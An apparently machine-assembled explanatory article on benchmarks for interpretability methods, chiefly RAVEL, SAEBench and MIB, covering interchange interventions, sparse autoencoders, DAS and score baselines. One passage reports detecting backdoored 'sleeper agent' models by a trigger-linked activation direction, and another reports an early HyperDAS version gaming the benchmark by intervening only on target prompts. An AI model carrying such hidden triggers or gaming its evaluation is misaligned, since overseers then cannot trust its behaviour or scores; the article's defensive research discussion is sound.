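# Benchmarks for interpretability methods: isolating attributes, steering under instructions, describing neurons and finding circuits

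## What a benchmark for interpretability methods measures

Interpretability research tries to explain what information a neural network holds about its input and how that information leads to the output. Researchers have dozens of methods for this, which often give conflicting results. A benchmark is a shared test with fixed data, a fixed task and a scoring formula, so that anyone can run a method and compare the result with other people's. Such a test is easy to set up for an image classifier because somebody knows what is in each picture, but usually nobody knows the right answer for an interpretability method.

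Suppose two teams study a language model that completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". One reports that the model stores the continent in forty neurons in layer 10, and the other reports that it uses a single direction in layer 15. Both have charts in which European and Asian cities form separate clusters. Training adjusted billions of numbers in the model without labelling any of them, so there is no record to check either report against. Both teams could be wrong, or they could both be right, because a model may hold the same information in several places. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that finding a direction that turns a model's refusals on or off does not show that the model represents refusal only there.

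### Neurons, features and featurizers

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, called a hidden vector, and its layers keep changing that vector until the last one can produce a next token. A neuron, in the sense that matters here, is one dimension of such a vector. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, keep one running vector per token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it:

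h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms it within a single token. Each layer adds to the output of earlier layers instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can remain available much later. This is one reason the same information can be stored in more than one place.

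Looking for the continent in a single neuron mostly fails. Neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, and changing it disturbs the model's behaviour on all of them. The usual explanation, still a hypothesis, is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions. In the residual stream, there is also no operation that singles out individual dimensions, so there is no particular reason for a concept to line up with one.

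Researchers look for features, which Barez and colleagues define as geometric structures in a model's activations (the values its neurons take on a given input) that predict the presence of a concept and causally affect related behaviour. A feature is usually a direction, a subspace or a unit that another network has learned. A featurizer is a function that converts neuron values into feature values, with an inverse that converts them back. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark about changing one attribute of an entity without changing the others, describes several different methods as featurizers, which makes it possible to score them on the same test.

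The featurizer that comes up most often is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Its encoder E turns a hidden vector h into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and its decoder D tries to rebuild h from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(E(h))‖² + λ‖E(h)‖₁

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs that expanded 4,096 dimensions into 16,384 features. Training uses no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents. The inverse is also only approximate. Unless the reconstruction is perfect, passing a vector through the SAE changes it, which makes the explanation less faithful to the original model.

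Training good SAEs takes a lot of compute, so many studies use Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and look up descriptions of the features on Neuronpedia, a public site. A newer set, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models.

### Swapping a feature

The main tool for testing a claim about a feature is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. It runs the model on one input, with one feature set to the value it has on another input.

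To test whether a feature encodes a city's continent, a researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and records the feature's value. The researcher then runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of", replaces the Paris value with the Tokyo value, converts the features back to neuron values, and lets the model finish the sentence. If it now writes "Asia", that is evidence that the feature encodes the continent. The researcher then makes the same replacement with "People in Paris speak". The model should still write "French". If it writes "Japanese", the feature encodes more than the continent.

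Suppose the vector has two neurons, with values (4, 2) for Paris and (1, 7) for Tokyo, and the featurizer computes their sum and difference. Paris then has features (6, 2) and Tokyo has (8, −6). If the sum is the continent feature, replacing only Paris's sum with Tokyo's gives (8, 2), which converts back to neuron values of (5, 3). Changing one feature has changed both neurons, and swapping whole neurons could not produce (5, 3).

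Huang and colleagues point out that most conceivable interventions put a model into states that no input would ever produce. An interchange, which takes the feature's value from Tokyo rather than setting it to zero, at least uses a value that a real input produces.

The method also works for intermediate steps in a calculation. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), applies it to the carried 1 in addition problems. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry, and 30 + 47 does not. If a feature encodes the carry, then replacing its value in a run on 17 + 25 with its value from 30 + 47 should make the model output 32. This is a demanding prediction because 32 is not the correct answer to either sum.

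Steering is a blunter intervention, in which researchers add a vector to the residual stream while the model writes, to push the text towards a concept. They multiply the vector by a steering factor that sets its strength. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade outputs, usually assesses whether the text moved towards the concept. LLM judges can grade other kinds of output too. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, for example, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) had one rate from 1 to 5 how close a guess about a model's hidden habit came to the truth. Detection needs no judge when the examples have labels. The usual metric is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

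### Substitutes for the answer key

The two Paris teams can settle part of their dispute even though nobody knows which neurons hold the continent, because they know what the model should write if the continent changes to Tokyo's and nothing else does. The ground truth is then a predicted effect rather than a location, as in RAVEL and part of MIB. The weak point is the featurizer, the function that maps the model's activations to features. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to whatever causal explanation the researcher had in mind. A good score from a rotation is therefore stronger evidence than the same score from an unrestricted function.

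Labeled synthetic text is a substitute that takes less work to produce. If a language model writes a hundred passages about a concept and a hundred without it, each passage can be labeled from the prompt that produced it. AxBench, which tests whether a method can put a concept into an answer that still follows the instruction, relies on such text. However, the labels describe the text, and the model under study may not use the same categories internally.

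Researchers can also build the thing to be explained. In the FIND benchmark, methods must describe functions whose correct description the designers already know. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, apply a similar idea to whole transformers. They train small models so that the internal computation matches a chosen circuit, meaning a subset of components and connections that carries out the task, and they penalise any influence from components outside it. Scoring is then as simple as for the image classifier, because it only requires checking whether the method ranks the true components above the rest. Earlier researchers had compiled programs directly into transformer weights, which gives a known circuit but weights unlike those of any naturally trained model. Gupta and colleagues present their models as having both a known circuit and realistic weights. The same approach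 is used in the wider field of explainable AI, which has the same problem. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) reports "significant limitations" in nine widely used methods after testing them against explanations known by construction.

Descriptions of neurons in an ordinary model can be checked against the neurons' activations. If a description reads "fires on words for colours", a reader who has only that description should be able to predict which tokens activate the neuron, and anyone can check the predictions by running the model. This scales well because running the model produces the test data for every neuron. But a description can be right about when a neuron fires without covering any of its effects on later computation.

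The last substitute is to test whether an explanation is useful, without checking whether it is correct. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) lists, among other open questions, whether mechanistic explanations can achieve engineering goals, and whether they can do so better than black-box baselines, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to follow hidden decision rules, then asked a language-model agent to predict each model's decisions from ten examples, with or without the output of an interpretability tool. If the model will state its rule when asked, an agent with a tool may do well even if the tool contributed nothing, so its results have to be compared with those of an agent that has the same ten examples and no tool.

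### Present, used, or of use to someone

Suppose the first Paris team trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the continent from its forty neurons, and it is right 95% of the time. This suggests that the neurons contain the information, but even that takes some care to establish, because a flexible probe can learn almost any labelling. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real probe, a control that Barez and colleagues recommend. If the difference is small, the result may reflect the probe more than the model.

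Sometimes a user only needs information to be present in a model's activations, whether or not the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The detector was a difference-in-means direction, computed by averaging the activations over one small set of prompts and subtracting the average over a contrasting set. The prompts did not have to mention the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet the detector picked out triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. That is excellent for an alarm, but it does not reveal how the model decides to misbehave, and the direction could be a by-product that later layers never use.

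Interventions test whether the model uses the information. If swapping the feature changes the answer from "Europe" to "Asia", a later part of the model uses it. A null result is much weaker evidence. When researchers erase information and behaviour stays the same, the model may have a second copy or another route to the answer. Pushing hard along a direction can change the output even if the model's activations never move that way on their own, so a vector that steers the model successfully may or may not be part of how it normally operates.

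Neither kind of score measures whether a person can use the finding. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much more often people predict the model's behaviour correctly with the explanation than without it. Such studies are slow and expensive, and the little evidence there is suggests that people don't always understand or benefit from accurate explanations. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave participants explanations of a simulated AI's decisions and controlled how correct the explanations were. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted the decisions well above chance. Some of the accurate predictors also described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. The explanations resembled feature attributions, which show how much each part of the input mattered, so the result may not carry over to SAE features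 or circuits.

### The case for benchmarks, and an objection

Without shared tests, researchers tend to judge each family of methods by its own measures: SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits by how much of the model's behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how far they move the output. Yet people use all three to steer models. Barez and colleagues add that papers often show hand-picked examples and leave out simple baselines such as random directions. They also note that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably make an SAE better at downstream tasks. Researchers could improve a measure for years without making their methods better at what they want them to do.

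Mueller and colleagues describe a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". This is a good argument for building benchmarks, because they make the claim explicit and people can then dispute it. It is also a reason to read the task before the ranking. Different methods do well at isolating attributes and at writing fluent text on a topic, so a method that scores poorly on one task can still be useful for the other.

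One objection to these benchmarks is that they may create false confidence. Zach Furman argued in a 2025 forum thread that when researchers train models for capabilities, a public score tied to ground truth weeds out bad ideas, even if the methods behind them are sloppy. Interpretability has no such score for whether researchers understand a network's internals, he argued, so "no external benchmark will catch your mistakes" and researchers must design their own checks. As a warning, he cited *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, which applied standard neuroscience tools to a chip whose workings engineers know completely. The tools produced plausible explanations that missed how the chip works.

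A researcher who worked on InterpBench replied by suggesting models with a known answer. Furman agreed that this was worth doing, but objected that researchers can't be sure a realistically trained model learned the algorithm they expected, and that a model forced to learn a particular algorithm may not resemble a real one.

There is now evidence for the second worry. Szablewski and colleagues trained small language models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a belief in false facts about baking cakes, using seven training methods for each quirk. They matched the models on how often the quirk appeared, so that a tool could not succeed on one merely because its quirk was more obvious. The tools' success still varied widely with the training method. Researchers usually make such test models by adding the quirk after the original training, but quirks mixed into the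 original training data were often harder to find. The ranking of training methods by difficulty also changed with the quirk and the tool, so there is no simple way to correct for the training method.

Furman is right that a planted answer does not by itself make a benchmark trustworthy, but the claim that "no benchmark will catch your mistakes" goes too far. A method has a problem if it fails to find a planted answer under conditions that probably make the search easier than in real life, though success under those conditions is harder to interpret.

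## RAVEL: changing one attribute of an entity without changing the others

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) works on ordinary language models and needs no planted answer, because it takes its ground truth from facts about the world, such as a city's continent and language. In every test item, as in the swap of Tokyo's continent into Paris, the target attribute should change and the others should stay the same. Huang and colleagues released the benchmark with scores for seven methods and one crude baseline on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta.

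### Aims and data

Huang and colleagues want an interpretability method to be faithful to the model, to identify the causal effects of the model's parts on its output, to generalise to similar inputs that the model handles correctly, and to isolate individual concepts. RAVEL tests causality with interventions, generalisation with held-out data, and isolation by checking the attributes that should not change. It does not measure faithfulness separately. Huang and colleagues expect unfaithful methods to do badly, but their argument for preferring high scores includes the condition "assuming methods are faithful". This condition matters most for methods trained on the same objective that the benchmark scores.

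The data cover five types of entity:

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | continent, country, language, timezone, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | field, gender, country of birth, birth year, award year |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | past tense, third-person singular, pronunciation, definition |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | colour, size, texture, biological category |
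| Occupation | 799 | 50 | duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

Every entity has a value for every attribute of its type, and some attributes are more closely related than others. A city's country determines its continent, but not the other way round. Its timezone is a good clue to its country but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are largely unrelated, though both are numbers in a similar range.

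An attribute prompt, such as "Paris is in the continent of", is text that the model has to complete with an attribute's value. Some attribute prompts start with worked examples, and some use JSON, a data format common in computer code. An entity prompt only mentions the entity, and Huang and colleagues took these from Wikipedia. In one of their test items, the model has to complete "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in", and the feature's new value comes from the fragment "in what is now southern Vancouver". After the swap, the right answer is Canada if the feature is supposed to hold the country, and still Japan if it is supposed to hold anything else. The fragment doesn't mention Canada or prompt for a country, so the swap can only work if the model looks up the country whenever it reads a city's name, or if the feature carries enough about Vancouver for the model to look it up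 later.

If the model can't name a city's continent, a swap on that city would be hard to interpret, so Huang and colleagues kept the entities and templates on which Llama2-7B was most accurate. This left 2,800 entities, including 800 cities, with average accuracy between 94.3% and 97.1% depending on the entity type. For attributes with no single exact answer, they accepted a range of answers, such as any latitude within two degrees of the correct one. Because of the filtering, the scores describe only knowledge the model has firmly learned.

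RAVEL holds out test data in two ways. The Entity split puts half the entities in training, a quarter in development and a quarter in testing, with the same prompt templates throughout. The Context split divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on layer 7 and tested them on both splits. On the Context split, the probes were right at least 99% of the time for every attribute. On the Entity split, they were right 96% of the time for continent, 60% for language and 1% for a laureate's birth year. A probe can memorise a birth year from activations that only identify the person, but this doesn't help with people who weren't in its training data.

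### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Each test item pairs a base prompt x, which asks a question about an entity E, with a source prompt x′, which mentions another entity E′ of the same type. Write F for the feature that a method proposes for attribute A, A(E) for the true value of that attribute for E, and swap(F, x, x′) for the model's answer to x once F has taken its value from x′. For an entity type with k attributes, the scores are

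Cause(A) = P[ swap(F, x, x′) = A(E′) ], where x asks about A

Iso(A) = 1/(k − 1) × Σ P[ swap(F, x\*, x′) = A\*(E) ], summed over every other attribute A\*, where x\* asks about A\*

Disentangle(A) = ½ × [ Cause(A) + Iso(A) ]

P is the share of test items on which the equation holds. Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute that get the source entity's answer, and Iso is the share of questions about other attributes that keep their original answer. Averaging Disentangle over the attributes gives a score for each entity type, and averaging those scores over the five types gives the overall score.

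An invented test of a continent feature uses four pairs of cities and three attributes. The table shows the model's answers after each swap.

| Base city, with feature from | Continent (should change) | Country (should stay) | Language (should stay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, from Tokyo | Asia (right) | France (right) | French (right) |
| Cairo, from Lima | South America (right) | Peru (wrong) | Arabic (right) |
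| Toronto, from Delhi | Asia (right) | India (wrong) | English (right) |
| Beijing, from Madrid | Asia (wrong) | China (right) | Spanish (wrong) |

The continent changed as it should in three of the four cases, so Cause is 0.75. The country stayed the same in two cases and the language in three, so Iso is (0.5 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625. Disentangle is (0.75 + 0.625) / 2 = 0.6875, or about 69%.

### The score for doing nothing

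If the proposed feature is empty, the swap doesn't change the model, so all four continent answers in the table would be wrong and the other eight would be right. Cause would be 0, Iso would be 1, and Disentangle would be 50%. Huang and colleagues don't list this baseline, which is an inference from their formulas. It holds for any attribute as long as the model answers correctly before the swap and the two entities have different values for that attribute. An intervention that changed every attribute of Paris to Tokyo's would also score 50%, with Cause at 1 and Iso at 0.

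In practice, the floor can differ slightly from 50%. It is lower when the model gets some answers wrong without any intervention. It is higher when the two entities share a value, because leaving the answer unchanged is then correct.

In Huang and colleagues' results, one method's feature for birth year scored 98.6 on Iso and 0.3 on Cause. Its average was 49.5, even though the intervention almost never changed a birth year. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), Muratore and Mathis tested random subspaces on a version of the task in which half the questions concern the target attribute. A random subspace averaged between 50 and 62 depending on the attribute, as high as some of the trained methods. Scores were highest for continent, at 61 and 62 on the two models, probably because two random cities often share a continent.

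A result can look different when compared with the floor, the score of an empty intervention. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) used 40 cities and two attributes, country and continent, and plotted this floor beside its results. A method that swapped whole neurons scored about 71. To change the country, it swapped 89% of the neurons in layer 1, which changed the country 96% of the time and preserved the continent 46% of the time. To change the continent, it swapped 12% of them, which produced the right continent 48% of the time and preserved the country 97% of the time. If a little under half the pairs share a continent, these are roughly the numbers to expect from swapping every neuron in the first case and none in the second. A method may therefore score 71 without separating the two attributes at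 all.

### How each method chooses its feature

All the methods in the original comparison work on one vector, the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. They differ in how they divide that vector into features and choose which ones to swap.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It uses no labels, so the components have no assigned meanings. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the components, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They then swapped the components that kept a sizeable weight. These were mostly the first few components, regardless of the feature's size.

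They chose SAE features with the same kind of classifier. The SAE is also the only featurizer in the comparison with an inexact inverse, so its reconstruction can lose information. The other methods use rotations or the neurons themselves. Chaudhary and Geiger measured the loss by passing GPT-2 small's layer 1 activations through several public SAEs without swapping anything. The model still got about 95% of the cities' countries and continents right with the best SAE, but 1% or fewer with the worst.

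The classifier step also puts both methods at a disadvantage because it selects features that predict the attribute, while the benchmark scores features on whether they change the model's answer. This selection could cause a poor score even if the SAE has a good continent feature among its 16,384.

The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) is trained to find a subspace whose removal destroys information about the attribute. A classifier learns to predict the attribute from what remains of the vector, while training adjusts the subspace to make the classifier fail. The removed subspace becomes the feature. RLAP uses attribute labels throughout, but it too optimises for information present in the vector, without checking the model's output.

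Differential binary masking, or DBM, trains on swaps. It gives every neuron i a number mᵢ and mixes the two vectors:

new hᵢ = (1 − σ(mᵢ/T)) × base hᵢ + σ(mᵢ/T) × source hᵢ

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the mᵢ so that the model outputs the source entity's value, while a penalty discourages swapping too many neurons. The temperature T falls during training, which pushes each σ towards 0 or 1, so by the end each neuron's value comes almost entirely from one of the two vectors. DBM can only select whole neurons, which limits it if the model represents the continent along a direction that involves many neurons.

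Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the direction as well. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

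The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The base input is p = 0, q = 1 and the source input is p = 1, q = 1, so swapping p alone should make the answer true. Copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is false and h₁ doesn't stand for p. Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees recovers p and q as separate coordinates. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the answer is true. The network represents p and q separately, but in directions that don't line up with its neurons.

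In a large model nobody knows the angle, so DAS learns it by gradient descent while the model itself stays frozen. In RAVEL, the feature is a subspace of k dimensions, given by a matrix W whose k rows are perpendicular vectors of length one:

new h = (I − WᵀW) × base h + WᵀW × source h

The first term keeps the part of the base vector outside the subspace, and the second adds the part of the source vector inside it. Training adjusts W to make the source entity's value the model's most likely answer. The researcher has to choose k, the size of the subspace, and Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048. Boundless DAS, a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size too.

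Plain DBM and DAS optimise only for Cause. Nothing in their training stops a continent feature from changing the language as well. Huang and colleagues therefore added multi-task versions, which also run the swap on questions about the other attributes and penalise any change in the answer:

loss = Cause loss + average Iso loss over the other attributes

The two halves have equal weight, as they do in the Disentangle score. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) used a different weighting when it applied multi-task DAS to the language attribute, sampling language questions five times as often as questions about the other attributes.

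### Results on Llama2-7B

Full replacement is a crude baseline that swaps the whole vector regardless of the target attribute. The table gives the overall Disentangle scores in percent and the labels each method used to learn its features. For PCA and the SAE, it omits the labels used in the selection step.

| Method | Entity split | Context split | Labels used to learn features |
|---|---|---|---|
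| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | answers expected after a swap |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | answers expected after a swap |
| Multi-task DBM | 53.7 | 53.9 | answers expected after a swap |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 | answers expected after a swap |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 | attribute values |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | none |
| Full replacement | 40.5 | 39.5 | none |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | none |

Huang and colleagues conclude that more supervision gives better results and that multi-task DAS was the best method of its time. Both conclusions hold up, but the scores are less impressive when compared with a floor near 50. On unseen entities, half the rows in the table fall below that floor, and the best method gets about a fifth of the way from 50 to a perfect score. DBM beats the SAE, but it scores only slightly above the floor, and the SAE scores slightly below it.

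Methods can also score near 50 by failing in opposite ways, so the separate Cause and Iso scores are more informative. With unseen cities, the SAE had an Iso of 81.9 and a Cause of 23.7, which means it usually left the other attributes unchanged but also usually failed to change the target. DAS had an Iso of 51.3 and a Cause of 73.0, so it changed the target most of the time but often changed the other attributes too. Multi-task DAS had an Iso of 89.8 and a Cause of 57.1. Its Cause was about 16 points lower than that of plain DAS, but its Iso was more than 38 points higher, so its combined score was better. Someone who wanted the strongest edit and didn't mind side effects would still choose plain DAS.

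Huang and colleagues tuned each method for the highest Disentangle score on the development data. If a method can't isolate an attribute, its best setting may be one that barely intervenes. This probably explains why DBM had an Iso of 98.0 and a Cause of 2.0 on the size of physical objects. Even multi-task DAS, the best-performing method, barely intervened on unseen verbs, with an Iso of 90.2, a Cause of 8.8 and a Disentangle score of 49.5.

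Huang and colleagues also varied the size of the feature, from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions. Larger features generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, as one would expect when more of Tokyo's vector is copied into Paris's. Multi-task DAS could score high with a feature that took up only 4% of the vector, but for most attributes the DAS methods scored higher with 512 or 2,048 dimensions, an eighth or half of the vector. If the continent feature takes up half the vector, the researcher has not narrowed down its location much.

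### Attributes that resist separation

Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate for every method that trained on labels. Changing a feature for country tended to change the language as well, and changing a feature for latitude tended to change longitude. Multi-task DAS could not separate either pair, even though its training penalised changes to the other attribute. Language and continent could be separated. The five supervised methods optimise different objectives but failed on the same pairs, which suggests that the cause lies in Llama2-7B. The evidence isn't conclusive, because all five look for linear features in the same vector.

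Country and language may be inseparable in a model because it infers the language from the country and stores no separate language for Paris. Changing the country of Paris to Japan should then also change its language to Japanese, but RAVEL marks that answer wrong. Huang and colleagues accept that perfect scores may be impossible for some pairs of attributes, and they treat evidence of inseparability as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge. Readers therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether the method missed a feature or the model never had one.

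Verbs may be an extreme case of this. A model could compute "wrote" from "write" when a prompt asks for the past tense, without storing it in advance. A swap would then have to change the verb itself, along with its definition and pronunciation. The scores fit that account, as neither method changed only the past tense on unseen verbs. The past-tense feature from plain DAS had a Cause of 92.0 and an Iso of 11.9, while the one from multi-task DAS had 1.2 and 88.4.

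With plain DAS, swapping the continent feature also changed the timezone 62% of the time. Huang and colleagues point out that the timezone usually begins with the name of the continent, as in "Europe/Paris", so part of this entanglement comes from the format of the answers. Multi-task DAS removed most of the entanglement.

Iso understates how serious a single entangled pair is, because it gives equal weight to every attribute besides the target. A city has five of these, so a country feature that always changed the language but none of the other four would lose 20 points of Iso and only 10 points of Disentangle. Anyone who needs to change one attribute while protecting another has to check that pair directly.

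How well a method separates attributes also depends on the layer. Huang and colleagues trained multi-task DAS to find the country feature at different layers of Llama2-7B, which has 32. In the early layers, the features did not generalize to unseen cities, so Cause was low. Cause was fairly high from layer 8 onwards, and Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. The detailed results use layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for every other entity type. In GPT-2 small, Chaudhary and Geiger found that DAS performed worse after layer 7. They attribute this to the model moving its knowledge of the city away from the city's own token, after which a swap at that token comes too late.

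### Other tokens, and methods trained on the test

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction to one token is a limitation. Names often span several tokens, and later tokens can attend directly to the earlier ones. This may be why full replacement scored 40.5 rather than the 50 that a perfect change of identity would have scored.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, tested the one-token restriction on the newer Llama3-8B. HyperDAS is a network that reads a description such as "the country of a city" and chooses both the tokens and the subspace for the swap. Its average Disentangle score was 84.7, against 76.0 for multi-task DAS, and it chose more than one token in 53% of cases. This suggests that one token is too few, but part of the gain may come from edits that work without showing where the model stores the attribute. For city names three tokens long, the best version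 mostly read from the last token of the source name and wrote into the second-to-last token of the base name. Sun and colleagues argue that a method that has located a concept should read and write in the same place. The version they trained towards this averaged 76.9, hardly better than multi-task DAS. It was far ahead on cities, at about 84 against 67, but slightly behind on laureates and occupations and well behind on verbs. Searching over tokens therefore seems to help with only some kinds of entity.

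In the same work, an early version of HyperDAS exploited the benchmark. It could see which attribute the base prompt asked about, and it learned during training to intervene only when that was the target attribute. Doing nothing on the other prompts satisfies Iso without isolating anything. Sun and colleagues fixed this by hiding the part of the prompt that revealed the attribute. Multi-task DAS can't use this trick, because it applies the same fixed subspace to every question about a city. However, it also trains on a smooth version of the score used to rank it. Testing on held-out entities and prompts guards against memorising the training items, but it doesn't show that the learned swap works through the mechanism the model normally uses.

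Geiger and colleagues tested how much DAS could invent by running it on random, untrained networks that could only guess at their task. In small networks, DAS could not raise the share of swaps with the expected result, but it increasingly could as the hidden layer grew to many times the size of the 16-number input. They took the test as reassurance that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour from random structure, though it also shows that DAS can produce more of the expected results in an untrained network if the vector is large enough. Restricting DAS to rotations helps limit this. Complex mappings can match even an untrained network, but the linear maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) came close to a perfect match only once the network had fully learned its task.

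Even a linear swap can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a direction made of two parts. One varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, and the other would affect the output but hardly varies in normal use. Swapping along the combined direction carries the first part's variation into the second, so the answer changes through a normally dormant pathway. Swapping the whole vector is a useful check because it barely changes the dormant part. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts a case in which swapping one such direction cut a model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while swapping the whole MLP layer that contained it had no comparable effect. Huang and colleagues report only the combined score for full replacement, without a separate Cause score, so their results don't allow this comparison.

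*RAVEL* also warns that a different model might favour different methods, and asks researchers to rebuild the test for each new model. *MIB* and *SAEBench* (2025), a test suite for SAEs, have since adopted the task for newer models. SAEBench chooses the SAE features with a trained mask instead of a classifier.

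## The RAVEL task in SAEBench and MIB

SAEBench and MIB kept the RAVEL task but used a trained mask in place of the classifier that had put SAEs at a disadvantage. SAEBench uses the task to compare SAE designs, while MIB uses it to compare SAEs with other methods. In MIB, the task is one case of the broader question of whether a model carries out the algorithm a researcher thinks it does.

### Which SAE designs do best

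Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs for *SAEBench* because most researchers were judging new designs by reconstruction and sparsity alone. Their RAVEL test covers three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). They kept the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model was most accurate.

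The SAE encodes the vectors at the last token of "Paris" and of "Tokyo" into lists of feature values. The mask selects which of Tokyo's values to copy into Paris's list. The decoder then turns the edited list back into a vector, and the model continues from there. Half of the mask's 7,000 training examples train it to change the target attribute, and the other half train it to leave the other attributes alone. The score is the average of Cause and Iso, as in RAVEL.

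The decoded vector never quite matches the original. In some of their other tests, Karvonen and colleagues add the difference back after the intervention. On RAVEL, doing so often lowered the score by about 0.02, so they skipped this step. Perhaps the difference still carries information about Paris.

SAEBench has seven other tests. One measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations, and another has a language model predict from a feature's description which passages activate it. Sparse probing checks whether a single feature can sort texts by properties such as topic or language. The absorption test checks whether a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a narrower one activates instead, for example when a "starts with S" feature misses certain S-words. In the unlearning test, researchers suppress features to remove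 dangerous biology knowledge while keeping other knowledge. The last two tests delete features from the input of simple classifiers. One checks whether this removes an unwanted cue, such as gender from a classifier of professions, and the other checks whether deleting one class's features leaves the other classes unaffected.

On RAVEL, the Matryoshka design came first and the standard ReLU design came last. A Matryoshka SAE learns broad and narrow features together by requiring small groups of its features to rebuild the activations without the rest. It did worse on reconstruction than designs it beat on RAVEL, so choosing an SAE by reconstruction would have meant missing the best one for this task. Its lead held in the usual range of about 40 to 200 active features per token, but often disappeared above that. A supervised baseline that combined multi-task DAS with a mask scored 0.87. This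 score can't be compared with that of multi-task DAS in the original RAVEL, which used a different model and more attributes, often harder ones.

SAEs also scored higher on RAVEL when more of their features were active, and unexpectedly did best with more than 400 per token. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because an SAE with few active features has to combine several concepts in each one. But people often find features easier to interpret when fewer are active, so the best setting for swapping attributes may be a poor one for interpreting features.

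Two papers show that the RAVEL score reveals little about individual features. *C²R* (2026) presents a training method that reduces absorption, but SAEs trained with it scored about the same on RAVEL as ordinary SAEs of the same type. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines features that a mask chose for editing a city's country. Removing these features one at a time had widely varying effects on the output. For example, suppressing a "France" feature might make "Japan" more likely after one prompt and "Spanish" more likely after another. A mask can find a set of features that works as a group even if none of them reliably controls the country alone.

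### Testing a whole algorithm

MIB's causal variable track starts from a causal model, a small algorithm with named variables that might describe how the language model solves a task. The researcher picks a variable and proposes an alignment between it and the features of a hidden vector that hold it. If the alignment is right, changing the variable in the algorithm and swapping the features in the language model should lead to the same answer. When this holds for every intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the language model, a simpler description that keeps its cause-and-effect structure.

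In the addition example, the algorithm adds the ones digits, sets the carry to 1 if the result is above 9, and adds the carry to the sum of the tens digits.

| Variable | 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 17 + 25, with the carry from 30 + 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ones digits | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| Carry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of tens digits | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Answer | 42 | 77 | 32 |

After the same swap, the language model should also write 32. An answer of 42 would mean that the swap did nothing, and 77 that it copied the whole problem. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the two agree:

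accuracy = share of pairs (b, c) where algorithm(b, with X from c) = model(b, with the features for X from c)

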